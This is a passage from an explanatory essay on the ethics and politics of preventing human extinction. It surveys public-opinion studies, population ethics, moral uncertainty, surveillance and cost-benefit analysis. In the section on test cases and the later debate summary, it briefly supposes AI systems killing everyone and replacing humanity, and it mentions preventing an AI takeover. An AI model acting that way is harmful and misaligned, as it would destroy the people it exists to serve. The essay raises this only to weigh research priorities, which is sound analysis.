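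The importance people give to preventing human extinction depends on how researchers ask about it. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it alone, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But it came sixth when another 251 Americans ranked eight goals, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other goal. They also varied more than if people had spread it evenly over the eight places, so many must have put it near the top or the bottom.

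In one sample, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but their median threshold for putting prevention first was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues call these thresholds remarkably high, but they make more sense if only living people count. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths over a century comes to 4 million expected deaths a year, fewer than cancer causes. A 30% chance comes to 24 million a year, roughly as many as heart disease and strokes cause. Someone who counts only living people could therefore put healthcare first without miscalculating.

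There is little sign that people reason this way. In one experiment, some participants first said how high the risk to a city of a million people would have to be before it should become the top priority. This lowered their threshold for human extinction from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority than other participants did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change priorities either, though most trainees could do the calculations. The comparison groups, which had no such prompting or training, also gave conflicting results. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour work on extinction over other social goals, they averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. Opinions that shift this easily are a poor guide to how much a government should spend.

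### Evidence from more countries

The widest survey of these values is by Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*. They asked 3,619 people in seven countries to rate twelve principles about future generations from 0 to 6. One was that people today should ensure that humanity and civilisation do not cease to exist because of their actions. Another was that they should maximise the total well-being of present and future people. The table gives the average score for each and its rank among the twelve.

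| Country | Survival | Maximising total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 (2nd) | 4.65 (11th) |
| France | 5.01 (2nd) | 4.66 (8th) |
| Japan | 4.60 (3rd) | 4.19 (9th) |
| China | 5.21 (3rd) | 4.86 (9th) |
| India | 5.13 (9th) | 5.17 (7th) |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.25 (7th) | 5.17 (11th) |
| South Africa | 5.27 (6th) | 5.07 (10th) |
| All seven | 5.06 (3rd) | 4.84 (10th) |

Survival is popular in every country, and it scores higher than maximising total well-being in all but India. Keeping nature and society clean for future people ranked highest overall, ahead of not harming them. But people liked all twelve principles, and the highest and lowest averages differ by only half a point. Indians ranked survival ninth but gave it a higher score than Americans, who ranked it second.

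The wording also limits what the scores can show. The survival principle covers only an end that we cause ourselves, so it is close to the Thomist duty and leaves out asteroids. The principle about total well-being doesn't address whether we should create more people. Respondents also didn't have to choose between the two principles. They answered online, and 92% of the Chinese respondents lived in cities and 85% had a degree, so they aren't representative of the whole country.

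Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues found in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations* that most people in representative samples from Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China said they cared about future generations. *How Much Do People Value Future Generations*, which describes the Spanish data, reports that most would also accept a lower standard of living so that people in the future could live better. But some who said they cared did not support public action to help future generations.

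Caring about future generations is also a much weaker commitment than strong longtermism. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire psychologists sometimes use, in which longtermism means nearly the same thing as great concern for later generations. A parent who worries about her grandchildren's climate could score highly on it without believing that the far future should determine most of what we do now.

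### Whether it is good to add happy people

Much of the case for long-term value depends on whether it is good to create happy people. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Population ethical intuitions* that ordinary Americans tend to think it is, though many philosophers find it intuitive that it is not. They asked 157 people to imagine adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much better), the average answer was 5.06. The average for adding an extremely unhappy person was 3.08, so people thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. Caviola and colleagues also report a survey by the economist Dean Spears in which only 15% accepted a strict procreation asymmetry, the view that creating unhappy people is bad but creating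 happy people is not good.

A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, suspects that people were thinking of the new person's effects on parents and society. An experiment by Caviola and colleagues partly answers this by describing an otherwise empty world, where nobody else could benefit. The happy person scored even higher there, at 5.64. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers expects answers to depend on which populations people can choose from. He thinks more people might accept the asymmetry if it helped them avoid a world crowded with barely worthwhile lives.

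The same people might not want the enormous populations that Bostrom describes. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 Americans to choose between pairs of happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, with plenty of planets and resources. People preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal population was 1.5 million. Some still worried about overcrowding, despite the instructions, so their answers may not be purely judgements about value. Even so, the results don't suggest that most people would regret a quiet world of a billion people for being too small.

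People were more consistent about misery. They preferred smaller unhappy populations to larger ones, and the preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. They also thought that happy people had to outnumber unhappy ones for a world to be worth having. When the good and bad experiences were as extreme as falling in love and being tortured, people said on average that about 75% of the population had to be happy. When both were mild and equally intense, the average was 62%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws the conclusion in its title from this research. The averages fit that conclusion, but when the intensities were equal, the most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say. The priority the worst futures deserve also depends on how likely they are, which the experiments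 did not cover.

### Philosophers, transhumanists and people who work on the risks

David Bourget and David Chalmers run the PhilPapers survey of philosophers. In the 2009 round, less than a quarter of those who answered favoured consequentialism, and about a third chose something other than consequentialism, ethics based on duties or ethics based on virtue, such as a mixture or no view. In 2020, when people could choose more than one theory, about 31% favoured consequentialism, 32% ethics based on duties and 37% ethics based on virtue.

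The figures are weaker evidence about views on existential risk than critics sometimes suggest. Many consequentialists reject total utilitarianism, and someone who believes in duties may think that preventing extinction is one of them. The 2009 sample also came mostly from leading departments in English-speaking countries.

Cremer and Kemp use the 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association to show how narrow a group transhumanists are. But the survey is nearly two decades old and covers only members of that association. It doesn't measure how many other people would welcome longer lives or better memories, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say that nobody knows how many would accept transhumanist premises.

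Schubert and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people committed to the field. Through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, they found 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Only 14% were women. Of the 28 who read the plain version of Parfit's comparison and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public. This is a large gap, though it comes from a tiny sample. These people apparently consider the long-term future without prompting, while most others think of it only when somebody mentions it.

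### Twelve questions about a good life

The evidence on flourishing comes from much larger samples. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report on 202,898 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong. They define flourishing as the extent to which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the setting they live in. Their main index averages the answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, with two questions on each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. For example, people are asked how well they understand their purpose in life and how often they worry about paying their monthly bills.

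The order of the countries depends partly on whether the index includes money:

| Country | Without financial security | With financial security |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) |
| United States | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

Several rich countries do well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships. Married people report higher flourishing than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against ranking countries by their averages, because translations differ and people in different cultures may use the same scale differently. They do not think these differences fully explain Japan's low scores, since Japan also scores low on questions with only two possible answers.

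None of this shows that people share a concept of flourishing, because the researchers supplied it. They started from what they thought cultures had in common, and left community, government and religion out of the main index partly because agreement about these is harder to find. One of the two questions about character asks whether people can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A person who thinks it wiser to enjoy today loses points for holding a different view of the good life. The index gives all six areas the same weight, though people may disagree about how much each matters.

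*The psychometric network of individual flourishing* explores whether the twelve components are related in the same way across the 22 countries. If they are, this will show that people with good health, for example, also tend to have good friendships, but not that people consider both essential to living well. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the survey that comes closer to that question, with new items on how much people value the various areas of flourishing. The survey now also includes mainland China, which raises the share of the world's population living in the countries covered from about half to two thirds.

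In *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health*, Burns, Sargent and Crisp (2025) asked 1,044 English speakers in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and Malaysia to pick the five statements from a list of 21 that best described flourishing. No statement won a majority. Support for the most popular, feeling calm and peaceful, ranged from 31% in Britain to 47% in Malaysia, and most differences between countries were small.

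The lack of a majority proves little, since someone choosing five of the 21 statements at random would pick any given one 24% of the time. The similarity between countries is more encouraging for those who believe in a common idea of flourishing. But the list concentrated on mental health and left out political freedom, and people who answer online surveys in English may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours. Only 19% of South Africans chose feeling close to their community, compared with 18% of Britons. Anyone who expected the answers to reflect ubuntu would want to repeat the survey in Zulu or Xhosa before drawing a conclusion.

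### What opinion can decide

Most of the British public disagreed with Parfit about the plain comparison. This does not refute him, since he expected that and argued that they were wrong. Surveys matter more when a philosopher relies on what people find obvious. If most people think adding a happy person is good, those who think it is neutral can't defend their view just by calling it intuitive.

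It is harder to say which answers should count as people's considered views. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad, since people who did better on a test of resisting their first answer were more likely to hold that view. But reminding people of the long-term future draws their attention to one side of the question, and vividly describing the victims might have moved their answers the other way. Other judgements are hard to fit into any theory. In some of Caviola and colleagues' experiments, people thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to total happiness.

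Public opinion should count for more in deciding what governments may do, because people have a claim to be consulted about risks and taxes they will have to bear, even if they are mistaken about ethics. But a government can't treat high ratings for survival as consent to any policy meant to secure it. Hiromitsu and colleagues asked which of the twelve principles would make a convincing case for a climate tax. Of those who found none convincing, 18% mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of everyone else, and many had rated the principles highly.

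Surveys can also test claims about what humanity wants. There is good evidence that people in many countries want humanity to survive, but not that humanity wants to fill the galaxy.

This makes some coalitions easier to build than others. People who disagree about future lives can work together against engineered plagues and nuclear war, and there may be more of them than they realise. Good Good Good's *New study* surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that they cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much other Americans did. A coalition for settling space to create as many happy people as possible would start with much less support. The evidence for this lower support is still limited, because it comes mainly from Americans answering questions about imaginary worlds.

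## Where the foundations give different verdicts, and how to act when unsure which is right

Nearly everyone in this debate condemns a sudden, involuntary extinction. It would prevent all future good, kill eight billion people, end the projects they shared and leave nobody free to decide anything. Even people who think an empty world would be better usually accept that it is wrong to kill people against their will. The foundations lead to different conclusions when some people survive or when the extinction is voluntary.

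### Four test cases

- Dictatorship: one ruler gains permanent control of the world and keeps everyone safe, healthy and entertained.
- Successors: people freely choose to have no more children, and sentient machines or posthumans carry on their civilisation.
- Half die: a disaster kills four billion people, and the survivors recover completely within a few centuries.
- Ban: governments permanently ban a technology that might lengthen lives and open up space, but might also kill everyone.

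Few authors discuss all four cases, so most entries in this table are inferences from their premises. "Yes" means the case counts as an existential catastrophe.

| Account | Dictatorship | Successors | Half die | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term value | Usually yes, because one ruler is unlikely to make the best of the future. Prevent it even at high cost. | No, if the successors live well. Help them to do so. | No, because almost all future lives remain. Put extinction first. | Yes, if it closes off most of the future. Delay the technology instead. |
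| Duties that do not count future lives | Usually no, because humanity and its work continue. Oppose the loss of freedom. | Only if humanity matters in itself. In that case, persuade people to continue it. | No, but it kills four billion people. Make prevention a top priority. | No, unless it ends work such as science. Weigh the danger to the living against the benefits. |
| Human flourishing | Yes, because nobody has a say in politics. Resist it. | Disputed, because the standard describes human lives. Make sure the last people live well. | No, if the survivors can live well again. Make prevention a top priority. | No, if people can live well without the technology. Accept the ban. |
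| Deliberation | Yes, because people can't act on their conclusions. Resist it. | No, if people chose it after long reflection. Postpone it until they have. | No, because the survivors can still reflect. Protect open debate during the recovery. | Only if nobody may ever reconsider it. Make the ban renewable. |
| Justice | Yes, because everyone lives at the ruler's mercy. Resist it. | No, if everyone had an equal say. Check that nobody faced pressure. | No, but it may be a grave injustice. Make those who create the risk pay to reduce it. | No, if the people affected agreed. Share the costs fairly. |
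| Shared facts without a shared ethics | No verdict. Estimate how likely it is and let the public judge. | Human extinction, with no verdict on whether it is bad. Leave that to public debate. | A global catastrophe, but not extinction. Estimate the risk and publish it. | No verdict. Estimate the danger and let the public judge. |

How bad the disaster that kills half of humanity is compared with extinction depends heavily on whether future lives count. If only people now alive count, preventing it is worth as much as removing a 50% risk of extinction. Including an expected 10^16 future lives makes it worth only as much as removing a risk of one in 2.5 million. The gap is smaller in practice because a full recovery isn't guaranteed. Even a 1% chance that the survivors never recover would add an expected loss of 10^14 lives, 25,000 times the number killed in the disaster.

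AI successors raise the question of whether the survivors have to be human. Forethought points out that if AI systems killed everyone and carried on, a civilisation of human origin would still exist. Someone who wanted only to keep such a civilisation going would therefore have no reason to work on AI safety, which is Ord's highest priority. This question had a large effect on participants' estimates of extinction risk in a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. One participant put the risk this century well below 1%, partly because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought such systems would probably not matter morally, and put the risk at about 90% unless governments enforce a moratorium. The two also disagree about the facts, but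 even if they agreed on every fact about AI, they could still give very different figures.

The disagreement about the ban, like the one about the billion quiet years, is over whether forgone technology counts as a loss. Suppose the technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add forty years to the average person's remaining forty. Someone who counts only the living should lift the ban, because each person risks about five months of life in expectation to gain forty years. Someone who expects 10^16 lives on Earth should keep it, because lifting it would lose 10^14 lives in expectation. But if humanity can't settle space without the technology, a permanent ban may lose far more lives than that, so a longtermist should want to wait until the technology is safer.

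The dictatorship case tests whether distribution matters in itself, including the distribution of power. Forethought lists an inescapable totalitarian regime among the existential catastrophes, but also says that a permanent dictator could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what he wanted. Someone who only adds up well-being therefore has to judge the dictatorship by the dictator's plans. If he would fill the galaxy with happy subjects, the total might be higher than in a free but quarrelsome world. Someone who objects to domination would still object to the dictatorship, whatever he planned.

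### Surveillance and the black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and he thinks humanity was lucky that this is so.

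His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate.
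- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If one person in a million would do this, that is 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

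States could respond by watching everyone all the time. Bostrom estimates that at $140 per person per year, this would take less than 1% of world output. A dangerous discovery might spread within hours, so governments would have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could switch it on. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He gives no overall verdict on whether governments should build it.

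Counting future lives can, surprisingly, favor letting a catastrophe happen. Suppose a new weapon is certain to kill 15% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, after which the survivors would recover fully. Surveillance would prevent this but add one percentage point to the chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who counts only the living will probably accept the surveillance, because it prevents 1.2 billion deaths and adds only a 1% chance that eight billion people lose their freedom. Someone who expects 10^16 future lives, and thinks life under tyranny is worth little, should refuse it, because the added risk amounts to an expected loss of 10^14 good lives.

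Now suppose the weapon instead has a 3% chance of killing everyone. The longtermist should accept the cameras, because three percentage points of extinction risk outweigh one percentage point of tyranny risk, unless the tyranny would be full of suffering. Critics often accuse longtermists of being too willing to give up liberty for safety, and that is a real danger when the threat is extinction. But when humanity would recover from the disaster, a longtermist has more reason than most people to resist a system that could become permanent.

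Someone who starts from justice would object to the system before any tyrant appeared, because it puts everyone at the mercy of its operators from the first day. The system's design therefore matters as well as the probabilities. Bostrom suggests that it could require the permission of several independent bodies to run, and could blur faces and names until an investigator needed them. These safeguards would reduce the domination but might not protect deliberation, because, as he notes, people who believe that everything they say is recorded may become guarded and conventional.

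Other critics dispute the facts. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether technological development has to continue. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that the field will recommend remedies that do more harm than good.

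Narrower measures avoid much of this dispute. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own the machines that make it. Governments could also require background checks in certain laboratories. These measures would cover only some dangers, as he says, but they would give far less power to anyone who might abuse it.

### How a theory with 1% credence can decide everything

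Someone who is unsure about these cases still has to act. One proposal is to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. We estimate how strongly each theory favours each option, which philosophers call the option's choiceworthiness, and multiply that by how likely we think the theory is to be true. We then add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord defend this rule for theories that measure choiceworthiness on scales we can compare.

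Giving weight to a moral view that is probably wrong, because much is at stake if it is right, resembles ordinary caution. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out that people lock their bicycles even when the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bicycle.

Suppose an official has to choose between Relief, a programme that would save a million people in poor countries, and Safety, a programme that would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. She has a 1% credence in total utilitarianism and expects 10^16 future lives. The rest of her credence is in theories that count only the living, one of which gives double weight to people in the poorer half of humanity. The table shows how many lives each programme is worth on each theory.

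| Theory | Credence | Relief | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living count | 70% | 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Only the living count, and the poorer half count double | 29% | 2,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Total utilitarianism | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 1,290,000 | about 100,000,000 |

Safety wins by a factor of nearly eighty, even though she is 99% sure that Relief is better. Relief would win only if her credence in total utilitarianism fell below about one in 7,800. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this problem fanaticism.

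Greaves and Ord find the same effect with more cautious figures. They suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people per century, and that people now alive can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice equals seven million lives, while the total view values the gain at 700 million. After subtracting the sacrifice, the total view favours the trade 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone who thinks the total view is only about 1% as likely as the person-affecting view should still follow the total view. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio rises to 100 million.

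Critical-level views, a related family of theories, could reverse the result. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's well-being is above a fixed level, which most defenders set higher than that of a life barely worth living. Greaves and Ord show that combining several such views, including the total view, whose level is zero, is equivalent to using one view with an average level. If future lives are likely to fall below that average, the same arithmetic favours a smaller population.

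Accepting the calculation also means accepting that a large enough world of lives barely above the average level would rank above any smaller world of wonderful lives. And there is always a more extreme theory to consider. If the official has a one-in-a-trillion credence in a theory that counts the 10^52 simulated lives in one of Bostrom's estimates, that theory outweighs everything else in the table. Forethought warns that if our credence in such theories falls more slowly than their stakes rise, the expected value has no limit, and the calculation can no longer guide us.

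### Remedies and their costs

The official could follow the theory she thinks is most likely, and choose Relief. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so this person would have to act as an egoist. Choosing the option that is most likely to be right avoids this problem but ignores the stakes. An option could be chosen because it is slightly better on theories with 51% of our credence, even if it is monstrous on all the others.

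Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, for example by making the distance between the best and worst outcomes the same on every theory. If the official does this for Relief and Safety alone, Relief wins by 99 to 1, but she is again ignoring the stakes. If she rescales over a wider set of options, she has to decide which ones to include, and adding an option nobody would choose might change her decision. Greaves and Ord think the total view could still dominate under some ways of rescaling. Forethought describes five ways and notes philosophers have not agreed on one.

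She could also ignore the most extreme theories, much as some sports drop a competitor's highest and lowest marks. This would protect her from wild theories, but it would also exclude a correct view that she found unlikely. For example, an official in a slave-owning society might have thought it very unlikely that slavery was an atrocity.

Newberry and Ord prefer to imagine a parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, so the official's two theories about the living would get 70 and 29 delegates, and total utilitarianism would get one. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. A small party can't dictate the result, but the others have some reason to bargain with it. The delegate for total utilitarianism might offer a vote on some other issue in return for a cheap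 measure against extinction. The result depends on which proposals come to a vote and how well the delegates bargain, so the method is less precise than it looks. If the delegates make no deal, the official has to accept a lottery.

Donors can divide their money in proportion to their credences, which here means 99% for Relief and 1% for Safety. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But a government can't adopt 1% of a permanent ban. Dividing the money can also miss a good compromise, since a programme that ranked a close second on every theory would receive nothing.

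The official could instead act only where her theories agree, which they sometimes do more than we would expect. Even average utilitarianism can favor humanity's survival. Greaves and Ord point out that people now live better than most of their ancestors did, so more generations at today's standard would raise the average over all of history. But this approach gives no guidance when the theories conflict, and inaction is also a choice. If a ban on a deadly technology lapses because the theories disagree about it, the people who wanted to use the technology are free to do so.

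None of these methods is clearly right, but a government has a particular reason to avoid the calculation that lets one theory outweigh all the others. Much of its uncertainty comes from disagreement among its citizens, and it could hardly defend letting the 1% who believe in total utilitarianism decide every question about the future. Bargaining between theories and looking for policies on which they agree both fit democratic politics better, and there is more agreement than the argument about vast populations implies.

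### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

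They propose a programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to the United States as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
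2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost for them alone.

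The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand. With their other figures, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a small change in this judgement could reverse the result. But those other figures are deliberately cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. The case for pandemic spending needs less guesswork. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year.

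Shulman and Thornley also think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny cuts in risk. It might pay scientists to stop working on risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies. Voters would soon remove a government that did this. A longtermist can reply that valuing future people equally does not require unlimited sacrifice from the living, just as valuing foreigners equally does not require a country to give away everything it owns. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't give a finance ministry a way to decide how much safety to demand for each billion dollars, and cost-benefit analysis does.

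They expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that followed strong longtermism, because each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once a government has paid for one, the other removes only a quarter of a point. A strong longtermist may still find that quarter of a point enormous, since with 10^16 future lives at stake, it saves 25 trillion of them in expectation.

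Cost-benefit analysis also favours some accounts over others. It values a life by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so a poor country using the same method would put a lower price on its citizens' lives. The main calculation also counts only Americans. Someone who starts from justice could support the programme but would reject this way of valuing lives.

### Whether preventing extinction attracts wider support

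A participant in the debate that Tremlett hosted argued that if so many people have reasons to prevent extinction, it should be easier to build a coalition for preventing it than for changing the values of the far future. Work on values would therefore be more neglected. MacAskill agreed with both points but, as in his work on Flourishing, thought that the neglect mattered more than the ease of building a coalition. He calculated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He also recalled that preventing an AI takeover had seemed hopeless to him until years of research and new organisations gave people something useful to do.

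Tremlett doubts that figures of this kind show what people would pay. Officials use the value of a life to compare small safety measures, but the same government would spend far more to free a few hostages. This is also a reason to be cautious about Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the benefits, though their comparison with other safety spending still holds.

Two other participants gave reasons to prefer work on extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction lasts forever, while the effects of changing values may fade unless something locks them in. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grant adviser, described attempts to change the long-run future, a little cynically, as power grabs by people with particular values. If he is right, opposition is a bigger obstacle to such attempts than neglect, because people who would work together against a plague may fight over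 which values should last.

But a cause's popularity doesn't depend only on whether it aims to prevent extinction. David Moss suggested in the same debate that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risks from AI, though he added that early research did not support this. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would change the quality of the future rather than its chance of existing, and most of the accounts give people strong reasons to do it.

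### Where the choice changes what people should do

At present, the choice of foundation makes little difference to whether governments should do more about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and unsafe AI. The United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and the best measures protect the living as well as future generations. A longtermist and someone who cares only about people now alive can support most of the same programmes for some time before they disagree about whether to spend more.

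The foundations would disagree sooner about refuges, which are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save hardly any of the people now alive but might save the whole future. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should build refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them for moral reasons. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

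The foundation also affects how to divide a fixed budget. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Someone who counts only the living should therefore spend a larger share on nuclear war than a longtermist, who should put more into AI and pandemics. The difference is smaller if a nuclear war would leave the survivors less able to cope with other dangers.

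The choice of foundation matters most for decisions that later generations can't reverse, such as a permanent ban, a worldwide system of surveillance or the replacement of humanity. Cost-benefit analysis helps little with these, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit. A reauthorisation clause can reduce some of the disagreement, because people who would never accept a permanent ban might accept one that expires unless renewed. The replacement of humanity can't be made temporary, so people would have to decide beforehand whether their successors need to be human.
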